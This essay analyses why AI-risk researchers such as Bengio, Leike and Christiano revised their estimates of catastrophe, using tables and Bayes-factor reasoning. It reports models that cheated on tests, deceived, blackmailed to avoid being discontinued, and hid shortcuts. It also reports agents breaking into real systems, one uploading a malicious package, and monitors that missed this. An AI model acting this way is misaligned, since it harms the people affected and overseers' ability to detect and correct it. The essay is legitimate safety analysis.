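The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors like this are extremely rare among possible predictors, and that nothing in training favours them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse a safe system. The paper also lists what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method for it.

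### From a working design to a lower risk

Bengio's research could support the claims that safe and capable AI is technically possible, that it will be ready in time, and that companies will adopt it. The risk falls a lot only if all three are true, because a safe design won't prevent a catastrophe if it arrives too late or companies don't use it.

Suppose Mira, the invented forecaster, attributes 15 of her 20 percentage points to AI systems escaping human control and 5 to people misusing AI. She gives Scientist AI a 25% chance of working. If it works, she thinks it has a 50% chance of being ready in time, and if it is ready, a 50% chance that every company that matters will adopt it. Success at all three steps would remove the whole risk of AI escaping control, and we generously assume that the futures saved this way turn out well.

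| Mira's view | Works | Ready in time | Adopted | All three | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Surer that it works | 90% | 50% | 50% | 23% | 17.4% |
| Surer about timing too | 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% | 14.5% |
| Surer about all three | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 9.3% |

Becoming much surer that the design works lowers her estimate by less than three points, and complete certainty would lower it only to 17%. If she had given timing and adoption a 20% chance each, raising the first claim from 25% to 90% would lower her estimate by less than half a point. Bengio could therefore have become far more confident in his design, as he says, without much change in his estimate of catastrophe.

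The first two claims are also in tension, because the version with the strongest theoretical support is the least likely to be ready in time. In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the mathematical guarantee requires training a model from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper and quicker but loses the guarantee, although he thinks the result would probably be fine. A version that can act as an agent, which is what companies want, might take "more years than months".

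He has reasons to be hopeful about timing. He doesn't expect Scientist AI to take a decade, because it can use the same kinds of neural network, training techniques and raw text as current models. LawZero had also raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April, and in September the Canadian and German governments awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio estimates that hundreds of millions would pay for a proof of concept. But he told Goldman that the work would take "a reasonable number of years", and the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

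Bengio argues that companies take risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, so adopting a design that offered both would be in their commercial interest. He thinks governments would also find it easier to demand safety once somebody had shown it was affordable. He also expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because companies would presumably already be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too absorbed in competing to consider a different method.

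Readers who commented on 80000_Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) raised harder objections. One compared a system that only answers questions to an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim, fighting an army whose AI shoots. Bengio plans to close that gap with an agent, but the reader couldn't see how it would match systems trained directly to act. Another expected many people to ask Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether they would survive it. Bengio partly accepts this objection, since he says someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the safeguards.

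### What else could have raised Bengio's hopes

Two of the usual explanations, deference to others and the good behaviour of current models, are unlikely to explain Bengio's greater optimism. He told Goldman that few of the people who worry about catastrophic AI risks share his optimism, and he said in *Introducing LawZero* that he was "deeply concerned" by signs of deception and self-preservation in existing systems.

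Relief at having a plan is a more plausible explanation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had been anxious about his children and his grandchild, who was one year old in 2023, and that deciding to act on the danger "saved" him from that anxiety. He added that turning fear into action is powerful even without a guarantee of success. A person could feel this relief whether or not the plan was any good. But Bengio had turned to AI safety by 2023, and his optimism rose mainly in 2025. Relief fits that timing only if founding LawZero, with its staff and funding, brought him more of it.

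Bengio also has a founder's interest in his own programme. The January interview appeared on the day LawZero announced its board, and a founder who doubted the central idea would struggle to recruit or raise money. Emphasising the danger also helps LawZero, so his interests favour both the alarm and the hope he expresses. But he had the idea about a year before he founded LawZero, so he may have founded it because he already believed in the idea. He also says things that someone only trying to promote LawZero would leave out, such as that nobody can guarantee the research will succeed.

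Asked in April why he had become more optimistic, Bengio cited about eight months of mathematical work that had turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety. This reason is specific and dated, but outsiders could not check it in January, when the work was still private. They could once the paper came out in July, and it shows that the work he had described was real.

It is less clear how much the work should have raised his confidence. Researchers can often find some set of assumptions under which the theorem they want is true, so Bengio may have been fairly sure beforehand that he would prove something. His confidence should depend on whether the assumptions will hold for a large model trained on real data. A big rise is reasonable if he learned over the eight months that the assumptions were milder than he had feared, but it should have been smaller if he mainly learned that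 he could state them precisely.

Bengio told Goldman that people shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image, which psychologists call motivated cognition, and that he had done so as an AI researcher. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade. He had read a book on the subject in 2019 and had taught a student who worried about it, but he told himself that the danger was remote. After ChatGPT came out, he thought about whether his children would have a future and could no longer tell himself that.

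Bengio says love for his children made him take seriously an argument he already knew. That emotion pushed him towards alarm, so feelings don't always make people complacent. Evidence also played a part. In an op-ed for TIME, he dates his change of view to January 2023 and attributes it to how far private companies had already progressed.

The same love now gives him a reason to want Scientist AI to succeed, and the research is once again his own. He told 80,000 Hours that everyone wants to feel good about their work, "including me". He also wanted reassurance in 2023, when he talked to people who thought AI would be fine, but they didn't convince him. That counts in his favour, though people find it harder to resist a comforting argument when it is their own.

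### Hope and alarm in the same months

Bengio has kept warning about the dangers of AI. In October 2025, after he had begun the mathematical work, Fortune (2025) reported his warning that an AI might choose a person's death over losing its goals. Fortune ran nearly the same story in May 2026, so anyone following the headlines could think he had changed his mind twice.

Only weeks after the optimistic interview, Bengio was asked whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transformed the world. "I really don't know," he answered in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, adding that managing the risks was progressing much more slowly than AI. That answer is about timing, whereas the confidence he expressed to Goldman was mostly about whether a solution was possible.

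After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI in *AI Is at a Turning Point*. Two days later, he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that such behaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless companies change how they train them, but that this outcome "is not inevitable". In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

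Hope about a solution is consistent with alarm about the companies, since a person can be sure that a safe method exists and that nobody is using it. An open letter to AI researchers that Bengio (2026) published in October is harder to reconcile. He wrote that he had "never been more confident that we are on a path" to AI under human control, but also that companies might be pushing humanity towards the brink and that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. These statements conflict if "we" means humanity, but he probably meant LawZero, since he had just described its funding.

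The events of that summer are a modest test of his explanation. If his optimism had come from a good mood, several months of frightening news should have weakened it. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents would not affect a proof about a different kind of AI, and his confidence in the design did not fall. But the incidents also made an alternative to current methods more attractive to governments, which a founder would find encouraging.

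### The missing figure

In the April interview, Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put his p(doom) at 20% in 2023, and asked whether it had since gone up or down. Bengio preferred to "stay out of the p(doom) game". He said there is no scientific data for calculating such a number, and that the probability could be small or large but was far too high for him. Without a second figure, the size test can't be applied to his change of outlook.

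The other numbers he uses are not estimates of how likely catastrophe is. He uses 99.999% to describe roughly how reliably Scientist AI should avoid deceiving people, and he mentions a 1% chance of disaster as a risk he would find unacceptable.

He did make one comparison, telling Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was now probably more likely than AI escaping human control, because he could see a way to prevent the second. But in Mira's example, even certainty that the design works lowers the risk of AI escaping control only from 15 points to 12, still well above the 5 points for misuse. For Bengio's reason to reverse the order, either the two risks were already close or he also expects companies to adopt the design in time. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the doubts he expressed about timing in February and about regulation in October.

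The comparison also does not show how his total estimate changed. If he lowered only his estimate of the risk of losing control, the total fell. But he says that the concentration of power has become much more important in his thinking, so he may have raised his estimate of the risk of dictatorship at the same time.

LawZero's experiments could test his confidence in the design. In April he planned to train small models from scratch by the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, and to adapt larger existing models. He hopes to see less deception without any loss of ability. If deception doesn't decrease, or the models become less capable, he should become less optimistic. He could make it easier to check whether his optimism follows the results, without naming a p(doom), by publishing separate probabilities that the design will work, that it will be ready by a given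 year, and that a leading company will then use it.

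## Jan Leike and the evidence of well-behaved models

Unlike Bengio, whose optimism rests on a design that no company uses yet, Jan Leike is optimistic because today's commercial models behave well. In January 2026, while leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had never been more optimistic about it. Other people may have lowered their estimates because of similar evidence without mentioning it. Leike gives it as his reason, so we can use his case to ask how large a change such evidence can support.

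### From a worried memo to firmer confidence

Leike was already optimistic in 2022, as shown by the title of a post listed on Longterm Wiki, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. But he was much less certain then about how the technology would develop. Developers later relied far more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Some researchers had long feared that this kind of training would produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people to protect those goals.

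The first heavily trained models seemed to confirm the fear. By Leike's account, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived people. Most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, although Anthropic fixed most of this before release. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the problem.

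Later models behaved better. Anthropic measures this with automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and a third judges the result. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned on this measure than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies had large effects. After Anthropic added training examples and tasks aimed at agentic misalignment, the rate of such misalignment fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

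Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He doesn't infer that the same remedies will align a superintelligence, but he thinks that model could work out what will. He expects such a model soon, since Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

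Leike also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models do. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear standard of success, and made little progress.

The memo helps show what drives Leike's opinion. Badly behaved models made him more worried and well-behaved ones made him less so, as the counterfactual check requires. But some of his relief in late 2025 must have cancelled out alarm from earlier that year. If the bad models doubled his odds that alignment is hard and the good ones then divided them by three, his odds would have fallen by a factor of only 1.5 since 2022.

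### A range from 10% to 90%

Leike's post contains no probability of catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that in 2023 an interviewer put their own p(doom) between 10% and 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. His estimate could have fallen from 80% to 15% since then without leaving that range, so we can't test his stated reasons against the size of any change.

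Leike's optimism is also about whether people can solve alignment, which is only part of the risk. He warns that there may not be much time, because AI has begun to automate AI research, and that knowing how to align a model is not enough if nobody does the work.

### How much good behaviour should count

We can still ask how much the evidence should lower the estimate of someone who does give a figure. Suppose Mira thinks aligning much stronger systems is equally likely to be easy or hard. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it is easy and 35% if it is hard, which gives her usual 20%. She expects current methods to work if alignment is easy and to fail at some unknown level of capability if it is hard. The more likely the methods were to have failed by now if alignment is hard, the more today's good behaviour should lower her estimate.

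| Chance of failure by now, if alignment is hard | Bayes factor | New chance that alignment is hard | Mira's estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 49% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 44% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 15% |
| 80% | 5 | 17% | 10% |

Good behaviour alone can bring her to 5% only if she was certain that hard alignment problems would have shown themselves already.

In *genericmodel's Shortform*, a LessWrong user argued for something like the top rows. They wrote that anyone could see three years earlier that training on human feedback would seem to work for quite a while, so its continued success should change little. One reply was that few people had been sure the methods would still work at this level of capability, so most of them should become at least slightly less worried.

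Another commenter listed things that had gone better than people predicted in 2022: Claude 3 Opus behaves as if it cares about human values even in situations far from its training, and models have not learned to hide their reasoning in code. The commenter put the whole update at about one bit, a Bayes factor of 2, which would take Mira to 15%. Others thought even that was too large, because chatbots such as Microsoft's "Sydney" had gone wrong in stranger ways than they expected.

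A factor of 2 explains little of the largest revision in this area, Dalrymple's fall from 40–50% to 5–8%, which divided his odds by between 8 and 19. According to Transformer, the good behaviour of current models is one reason he is hopeful about using AI to oversee stronger AI. If that evidence halved his odds, his other reasons must have reduced them by at least another factor of 4. He may have such reasons, since Transformer describes his thinking only briefly.

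### Whether the hard part has begun

Hubinger worked at the same company as Leike and thanked him for comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, which appeared about two months before Leike's post. Like Leike, he thinks using AI to do alignment research is a very good plan. But he expects that people will have to solve some of the hard problems themselves, partly because they must align the automated researcher first.

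The good news has led Hubinger to lower his figure for only the smallest of three risks. In early 2024 he named three ways a model might acquire bad goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to misalignment from learning to predict text, 10–15% to further training bringing out a malicious persona, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which would reward models for seeking power. He has since lowered the first to 1–5%. He gives no new figures for the others, because the bad personas so far have been easy to detect and developers have done little of the long-task training.

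Garriga-Alonso replied that Hubinger was ignoring failed predictions. Under the older case for doom, capable AI would be a ruthless optimiser, but today's models resemble the people whose writing they learned from. He thinks this failure should lower confidence in the whole theory.

Good behaviour from today's models should lower estimates of catastrophe, but some of the confidence that one pessimistic theory loses moves to other pessimistic theories. Suppose someone gives equal chances to three views: AI becomes ruthless by about human level, AI becomes ruthless only after much more training on long tasks, or alignment is easy. If today's good behaviour had a 30% chance under the first view and a 90% chance under each of the others, the first view drops from 33% to 14% and the others each rise to 43%. Half of what the first view loses goes to the second, which is the kind of worry Hubinger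 has.

Hubinger also had an answer to Garriga-Alonso's point that developers can learn from repeated failures. He argued that a misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass its goals on to that successor and leave a takeover to a later generation.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Leike and Hubinger's view that people can still check what models do. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he writes that models have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable and scalable, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. If he is right, researchers have begun to test the hard part, and good behaviour deserves a larger factor than Leike's "easy mode" description would allow. Barak attributes the improvement to models showing little scheming or collusion, which lets developers use them to monitor other models.

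Even so, Barak doesn't share Leike's confidence that AI can take over the research. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments while companies deploy models in ever riskier settings. In a passage reproduced in *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, Anthropic said in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can lead clients into more dangerous places than a novice could. Yearly improvement in models' behavior therefore doesn't by itself show that the danger is falling.

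The other researchers Transformer surveyed mostly accept the good news but doubt that it will last. Greenblatt expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models far exceed human ability. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

### A measure that guides the training

Leike's measurements are also ambiguous, because a falling score can mean that models are better aligned or that they are better at hiding misalignment. In *mkatavic's Shortform*, mkatavic raised this problem about Anthropic's report on a Mythos model.

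Leike partly answers the worry that models score well because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined Opus 4.5's internals to estimate how much it changed its behaviour when it recognised a test. It then removed a set of training data that had made the model suspicious of tests, and the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. That would be surprising if the good scores had come mainly from suspicion. Test recognition is still a concern, however. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but every model it tested could tell its evaluations from real use when asked.

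Anthropic also uses the audit results to decide what to fix, so they would probably improve somewhat whether alignment is easy or hard. The near-zero rate of agentic misalignment has the same weakness as evidence, because Anthropic trained directly against that behaviour. Blackmail was the best-known example, and a member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral" (quoted in Willison 2026). The disappearance of blackmail shows that developers can remove a conspicuous fault once they know about it.

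The models still had less obvious faults. Opus 4.5, the best performer in Leike's comparison, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time when instructed to report the problem instead, according to a comment under *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting*.

People's impressions of a model also depend on the work they use it for. A Redwood Research post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes giving Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and hid their shortcuts. The post's author would call a human colleague who did this "pathologically dishonest", but expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of it. The author thinks there is about a 70% chance that these particular problems will shrink greatly within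 a year, but expects similar ones to persist wherever experts can't easily judge the work.

Alignment research is often that kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone, because training would remove only the mistakes that human reviewers notice. Leike suggests having models replicate important findings many times, but copies of one model may miss the same errors. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistake, the chance is still 30%.

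### Incidents that the audits missed

The events of summer 2026 allow a removal test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident from January, the month of Leike's post. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

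Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

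Leike had called automated auditing the best measure available, though very imperfect. Anthropic now reported that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. A reader who had relied on those audits should therefore be somewhat less reassured. If the audits accounted for half of Mira's factor of 2, measured in log odds, no longer counting them would raise her estimate from 15% to about 17%.

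The incidents also weaken Barak's best piece of news. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack even without collusion between the two models, because it would have concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

Leike's claim that simple remedies work has better support. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four. It reported no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

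Optimists and pessimists should weigh the incidents by the same standard they used for good behaviour. Someone who lowered an estimate because current models behave well can't dismiss these failures on the grounds that the models are far from superhuman, and someone who thought good behaviour at this level of capability revealed little shouldn't treat reckless behaviour as decisive. The failure of the audits matters more to the pessimist's case than the reckless behaviour does, because it concerns people's ability to notice a problem.

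Leike does not appear to have published a new assessment since, so his own removal test remains open. In September Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track for one (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback, wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neither statement can be used to measure a change in estimates, because Hubinger's earlier post has no overall estimate, and Christiano's 2023 figure, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, covers a different outcome and period.

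### What Leike could see from inside

Leike's job gave him evidence that outsiders lacked, such as early versions of models and the experiment with the suspicious training data. Outside users see only what a company releases. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared during monitored use inside Anthropic, not in earlier tests. An insider may therefore have better reasons than outsiders for both alarm and hope.

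Leike also had an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Besides any financial interest, he had argued for his approach since 2022 and would naturally want it to work. The Redwood post suggests three reasons why Anthropic's descriptions of its models are rosier than the author's experience: different kinds of use, overreliance on the company's own measures, and possibly commercial incentives.

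Anthropic's first account of the July incidents partly supports that suspicion. The company called the incidents closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also told Congress in a letter that the incidents did not show misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. But Anthropic's fuller investigation found misalignment, and the company published that too.

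Self-interest can't fully explain Leike's optimism, because Hubinger worked for the same company and remained very worried. Leike also reports the failed work on hard-to-judge tasks in his post, which someone writing only to reassure investors would have left out.

### Spotting the same influence in other people's revisions

Other authors may have become less worried for Leike's reason without saying so. A revision soon after a model's release might suggest this, but releases are now so frequent that such timing is weak evidence. If companies put out 15 notable models a year at random times, about 70% of all dates fall within a month after a release. Timing is more useful for ruling the influence out. For example, the commenter who halved their odds in 2020 could not have been reassured by obedient chatbots, because there were none yet.

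Examples from personal use are a stronger clue. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso describes how Claude 3 Opus vents about being shut down when it is playing a role but accepts the idea when someone asks seriously. He presents this openly as evidence, so readers can judge it. If an author tells such stories but credits the revision to regulation, readers could suspect that the stories had more influence. But liking a model doesn't prove that it changed the estimate. Hubinger wrote that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, yet he was still very worried.

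If an author's stated reasons justify lowering the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 2, but the author lowered them by a factor of 6, months of pleasant experience with a chatbot could explain the rest. Mood or colleagues' opinions could also explain it, so the gap is stronger evidence that the experience influenced the estimate when the author also uses models every day and draws examples from them.

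Readers can also check which risk estimates the author lowered. A model that is easy to steer is less likely to escape human control, but anyone who obtains it can steer it towards harm. Leike notes that it would be easy to make a malicious Claude that was just as capable. If someone lowers their estimates for loss of control and misuse equally, and gives no separate reason for misuse, a general sense that AI has turned out to be pleasant may have influenced both.

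If the author will answer questions, it helps to ask which models they used and for what tasks, and whether a month with a model that cheated would have raised their estimate as much as a month with a well-behaved one lowered it. An author who says it wouldn't have, because current models are little evidence about stronger ones, has no grounds for lowering the estimate either.

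## What the cases share, where they differ, and how raised estimates compare

The six cases contain thirteen explanations of lower risk. Six come from participants in the 2023 study, three from forum comments, and one each from Young, Robins, Bengio and Leike. In the table, the counterfactual column gives the highest probability the author could have assigned to the good news beforehand without contradiction. "Open" means a reason has weakened or a test is due, but the author has not published a newer estimate.

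| Case | Before and after | Odds divided by | Type of reason | Size test | Counterfactual check | Redefinition check | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 65% to 55% | 1.5 | Which outcomes count | Passes | Does not apply | Explains the whole fall | Cannot be tested |
| Participant 2 | 60% to 30% | 3.5 | Other people's conduct | Fails on the news alone | Up to 57% | None found | Cannot be tested |
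| Participant 6 | 25% to 20% | 1.3 | Other people's conduct | Passes | Up to 94% | None found | Cannot be tested |
| Participant 7 | 22.9% to 17.5% | 1.4 | Evidence about prehistory | Passes | Up to 93% | None found | Cannot be tested |
| Participant 8 | 21% to 18% | 1.2 | Other people's conduct, left out at first | Passes | Does not apply | None found | Cannot be tested |
| Participant 11 | 4% to 2.4% | 1.7 | None given | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | None found | Cannot be tested |
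| Commenter, 2020 | 67% to 50% | 2 | Other people's conduct | Borderline | Up to 67% | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | 85% to 70% | 2.4 | Other people's conduct | Borderline | Up to 50% | Cannot be tested | No movement when one reason failed |
| Commenter, 2024 | No figures | Cannot be tested | Technical arguments | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |
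| Young, 2025 | 5% to 1% | 5.2 | More time and power for governments | Short by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 | Up to 96% | Cannot be tested | Open |
| Robins, 2025 | 37.5% to 3.4% | 17 | Mostly other people's opinions | Fails: his own factors give 11 | Does not apply | None found | Passes for one discount |
| Bengio, 2026 | No figures | Cannot be tested | His own research | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Open |
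| Leike, 2026 | No figures | Cannot be tested | Well-behaved models | Cannot be tested | Right direction | Cannot be tested | Open |

### Patterns, and how many cases support them

Only the smaller revisions passed the size test. Nine authors gave both their old and new estimates and a reason for the change. The four who divided their odds by 1.5 or less all passed, the two who divided them by 2 and 2.4 were borderline, and the three who divided them by 3.5 or more fell short.

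The method produces some of this ordering. Only Participant 1 and Robins said how strong their reasons were. Readers have to guess for everyone else, and a reader who allows a factor of 1.5 for any sensible reason will pass every small revision. A pass is also weak evidence that the reason caused the change. If Participant 6 rounds to the nearest five points, a fall from 25% to 20% could reflect a change from 22.6% to 22.4%, which is too small to need a cause.

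Half of the twelve people who gave a reason cited what other people were doing, if we include Young, whose four changes all work by helping governments. But Kokotajlo and three of the study's participants were reacting to the same few months of 2023, so these six accounts come from only about three separate occasions. Actions like these are easy to reverse, since staff can resign and legislators can repeal laws. An author who relies on them should be able to say what a reversal would look like, but only Robins, who cited the calm of insiders, did so.

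Of the people who cited technical progress, only Dalrymple gave estimates from before and after, and the published account of his reasoning is too short to test. Bengio, Leike and the 2024 commenter all cite research or the behaviour of models, but none of them gives both estimates. So the size test can hardly be applied to the kind of reason that many researchers would consider the best.

Authors presented beliefs they already held as new information less often than one might expect. Young did so with humanity's habit of predicting its own end, and the 2020 commenter may have done so with the safety teams. Participant 8 acknowledged that the old figure had left something out. Kokotajlo listed bad developments he had already allowed for and excluded them. Robins's discounts also rested on old facts, but he was explaining how he arrived at an estimate, so he didn't need new information.

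Only two of the twelve gave a size for each reason. Participant 1 put a probability on takeovers that people survive, and Robins assigned a multiplier to every discount. Robins does poorly in the table partly because he was so explicit. Readers can calculate exactly how far his factors fall short, which they can't do when an author gives only a list of reasons and a total.

The counterfactual check found no contradictions. None of the authors said how likely they had thought the good news was, so each could have been surprised enough to be consistent with the size of the change. The check still suggests a question to ask them. If Young had thought an encouraging two years and a discouraging two years equally likely, the discouraging ones should have raised his estimate from 5% to 9%, and he could tell readers whether they would have.

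Other patterns rest on only one or two cases. Redefinition explains one fall, which happened in the study, where the organisers had fixed the wording. Redefinition may be more common where nobody has fixed it, but one case can't establish this. The removal test has produced only two results, and they conflict. Robins's estimate moved when his reason failed, but Kokotajlo's did not. Leike is the only author who gives the good behaviour of current models as his main reason, so the cases can't show how often it lowers estimates without the author mentioning it.

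### Carlsmith's rise from 5% to above 10%

If people's moods and social circles can lower their estimates, they can also raise them, so the same tests should apply to the reasons of people who became more worried. Carlsmith made his report on AI risk public in April 2021, with an estimate of about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

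The odds grew by a factor of at least 2.1. Expecting AI sooner can't by itself explain that, because even if he had gone from 65% to certainty that advanced systems would exist by 2070, his estimate would have risen only to 7.7%. He must have come to think such systems more dangerous. If he kept the 65%, an overall estimate of 10% implies a risk of about 15% once the systems exist, roughly double his earlier figure for that risk.

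Redefinition is unlikely to explain the change, because both numbers are estimates for the same question in the same report. Two months before the note, Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* still defined catastrophe broadly, as an event that could destroy humanity's whole future potential.

Carlsmith's stated reason was that he expected to be far more frightened by such machines than an 8% risk would warrant. Like Participant 8's reason, this is a correction, and it explains why he raised his estimate but not by how much. Someone who moved to 12% or 40% could give the same explanation, so the size test can't rule it out. Carlsmith's reason is also a feeling, as Young's was, and he worked at a foundation that funded research on AI risk, among people who took the danger seriously. A reader who suspects that being around calm people lowered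 Robins's estimate has equal reason to suspect that being around worried people raised Carlsmith's. But Carlsmith raised his estimate six months before ChatGPT's release, so the alarm that followed the release did not influence him.

According to Carlsmith, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Few people apply this limit to themselves. If 5 of 100 equally likely futures end in catastrophe, the current estimate should be 5%. For that estimate to rightly reach 10% in 60 of those futures, 6 of the 60 would have to end in catastrophe, but there are only 5.

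When the estimate starts low, the limit is much tighter for rises than for falls. A person at 5% could be 96% sure of eventually dropping to 1%, but at most 50% sure of ever reaching 10%. Most people who think catastrophe unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time, and Carlsmith treats steadily growing worry in such a person as a red flag. He makes an exception for someone who thinks the risk is small but depends on a likely event. That person can expect to become somewhat more worried as AI approaches, before the danger passes. In his own case, the exception covers only the rise from 5% to 7.7%.

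People who become more worried can also react to evidence they already expected as if it were new. Carlsmith describes reading a 2023 paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. It left him more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. By his own account, the paper should not have changed his view, because a friend had predicted experiments of that kind months earlier and he had agreed.

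### Christiano and the difference between sooner and more dangerous

In April 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance of mass deaths, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He warned that he gave different numbers on different days.

In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells's subheading attributes a stronger claim to him, that AI will probably kill most of us.

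Christiano gave figures a few days later, on a podcast. Asked in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, how likely a takeover was within 6 to 12 months, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts his estimate of takeover close to 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

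Christiano's 50% is conditional and his 22% was not, so the two figures don't show that his odds of takeover grew by a factor of 3.5. Suppose he thought it 70% likely that companies would act, and that acting would cut the three-year risk to 10%. His unconditional estimate would then be 22%, the same as in 2023. But the 2023 figure had no deadline, so even 22% for the next three years alone would suggest that his total estimate has gone up, though readers can't tell by how much.

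Christiano's one-year figures are a 10% chance of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. Dividing the first by the second removes the effect of timing and gives a takeover risk of about 30% if superintelligence arrives. This is rough, because the one-in-three chance applies only if there is no slowdown, while the 10% has no such condition. If the one-year takeover risk without a slowdown is 15%, the risk given superintelligence is 45%. In 2023 Christiano more or less assumed that people would eventually build such systems, so his 22% from then is roughly comparable. On these assumptions, his odds of takeover given superintelligence have grown by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.9.

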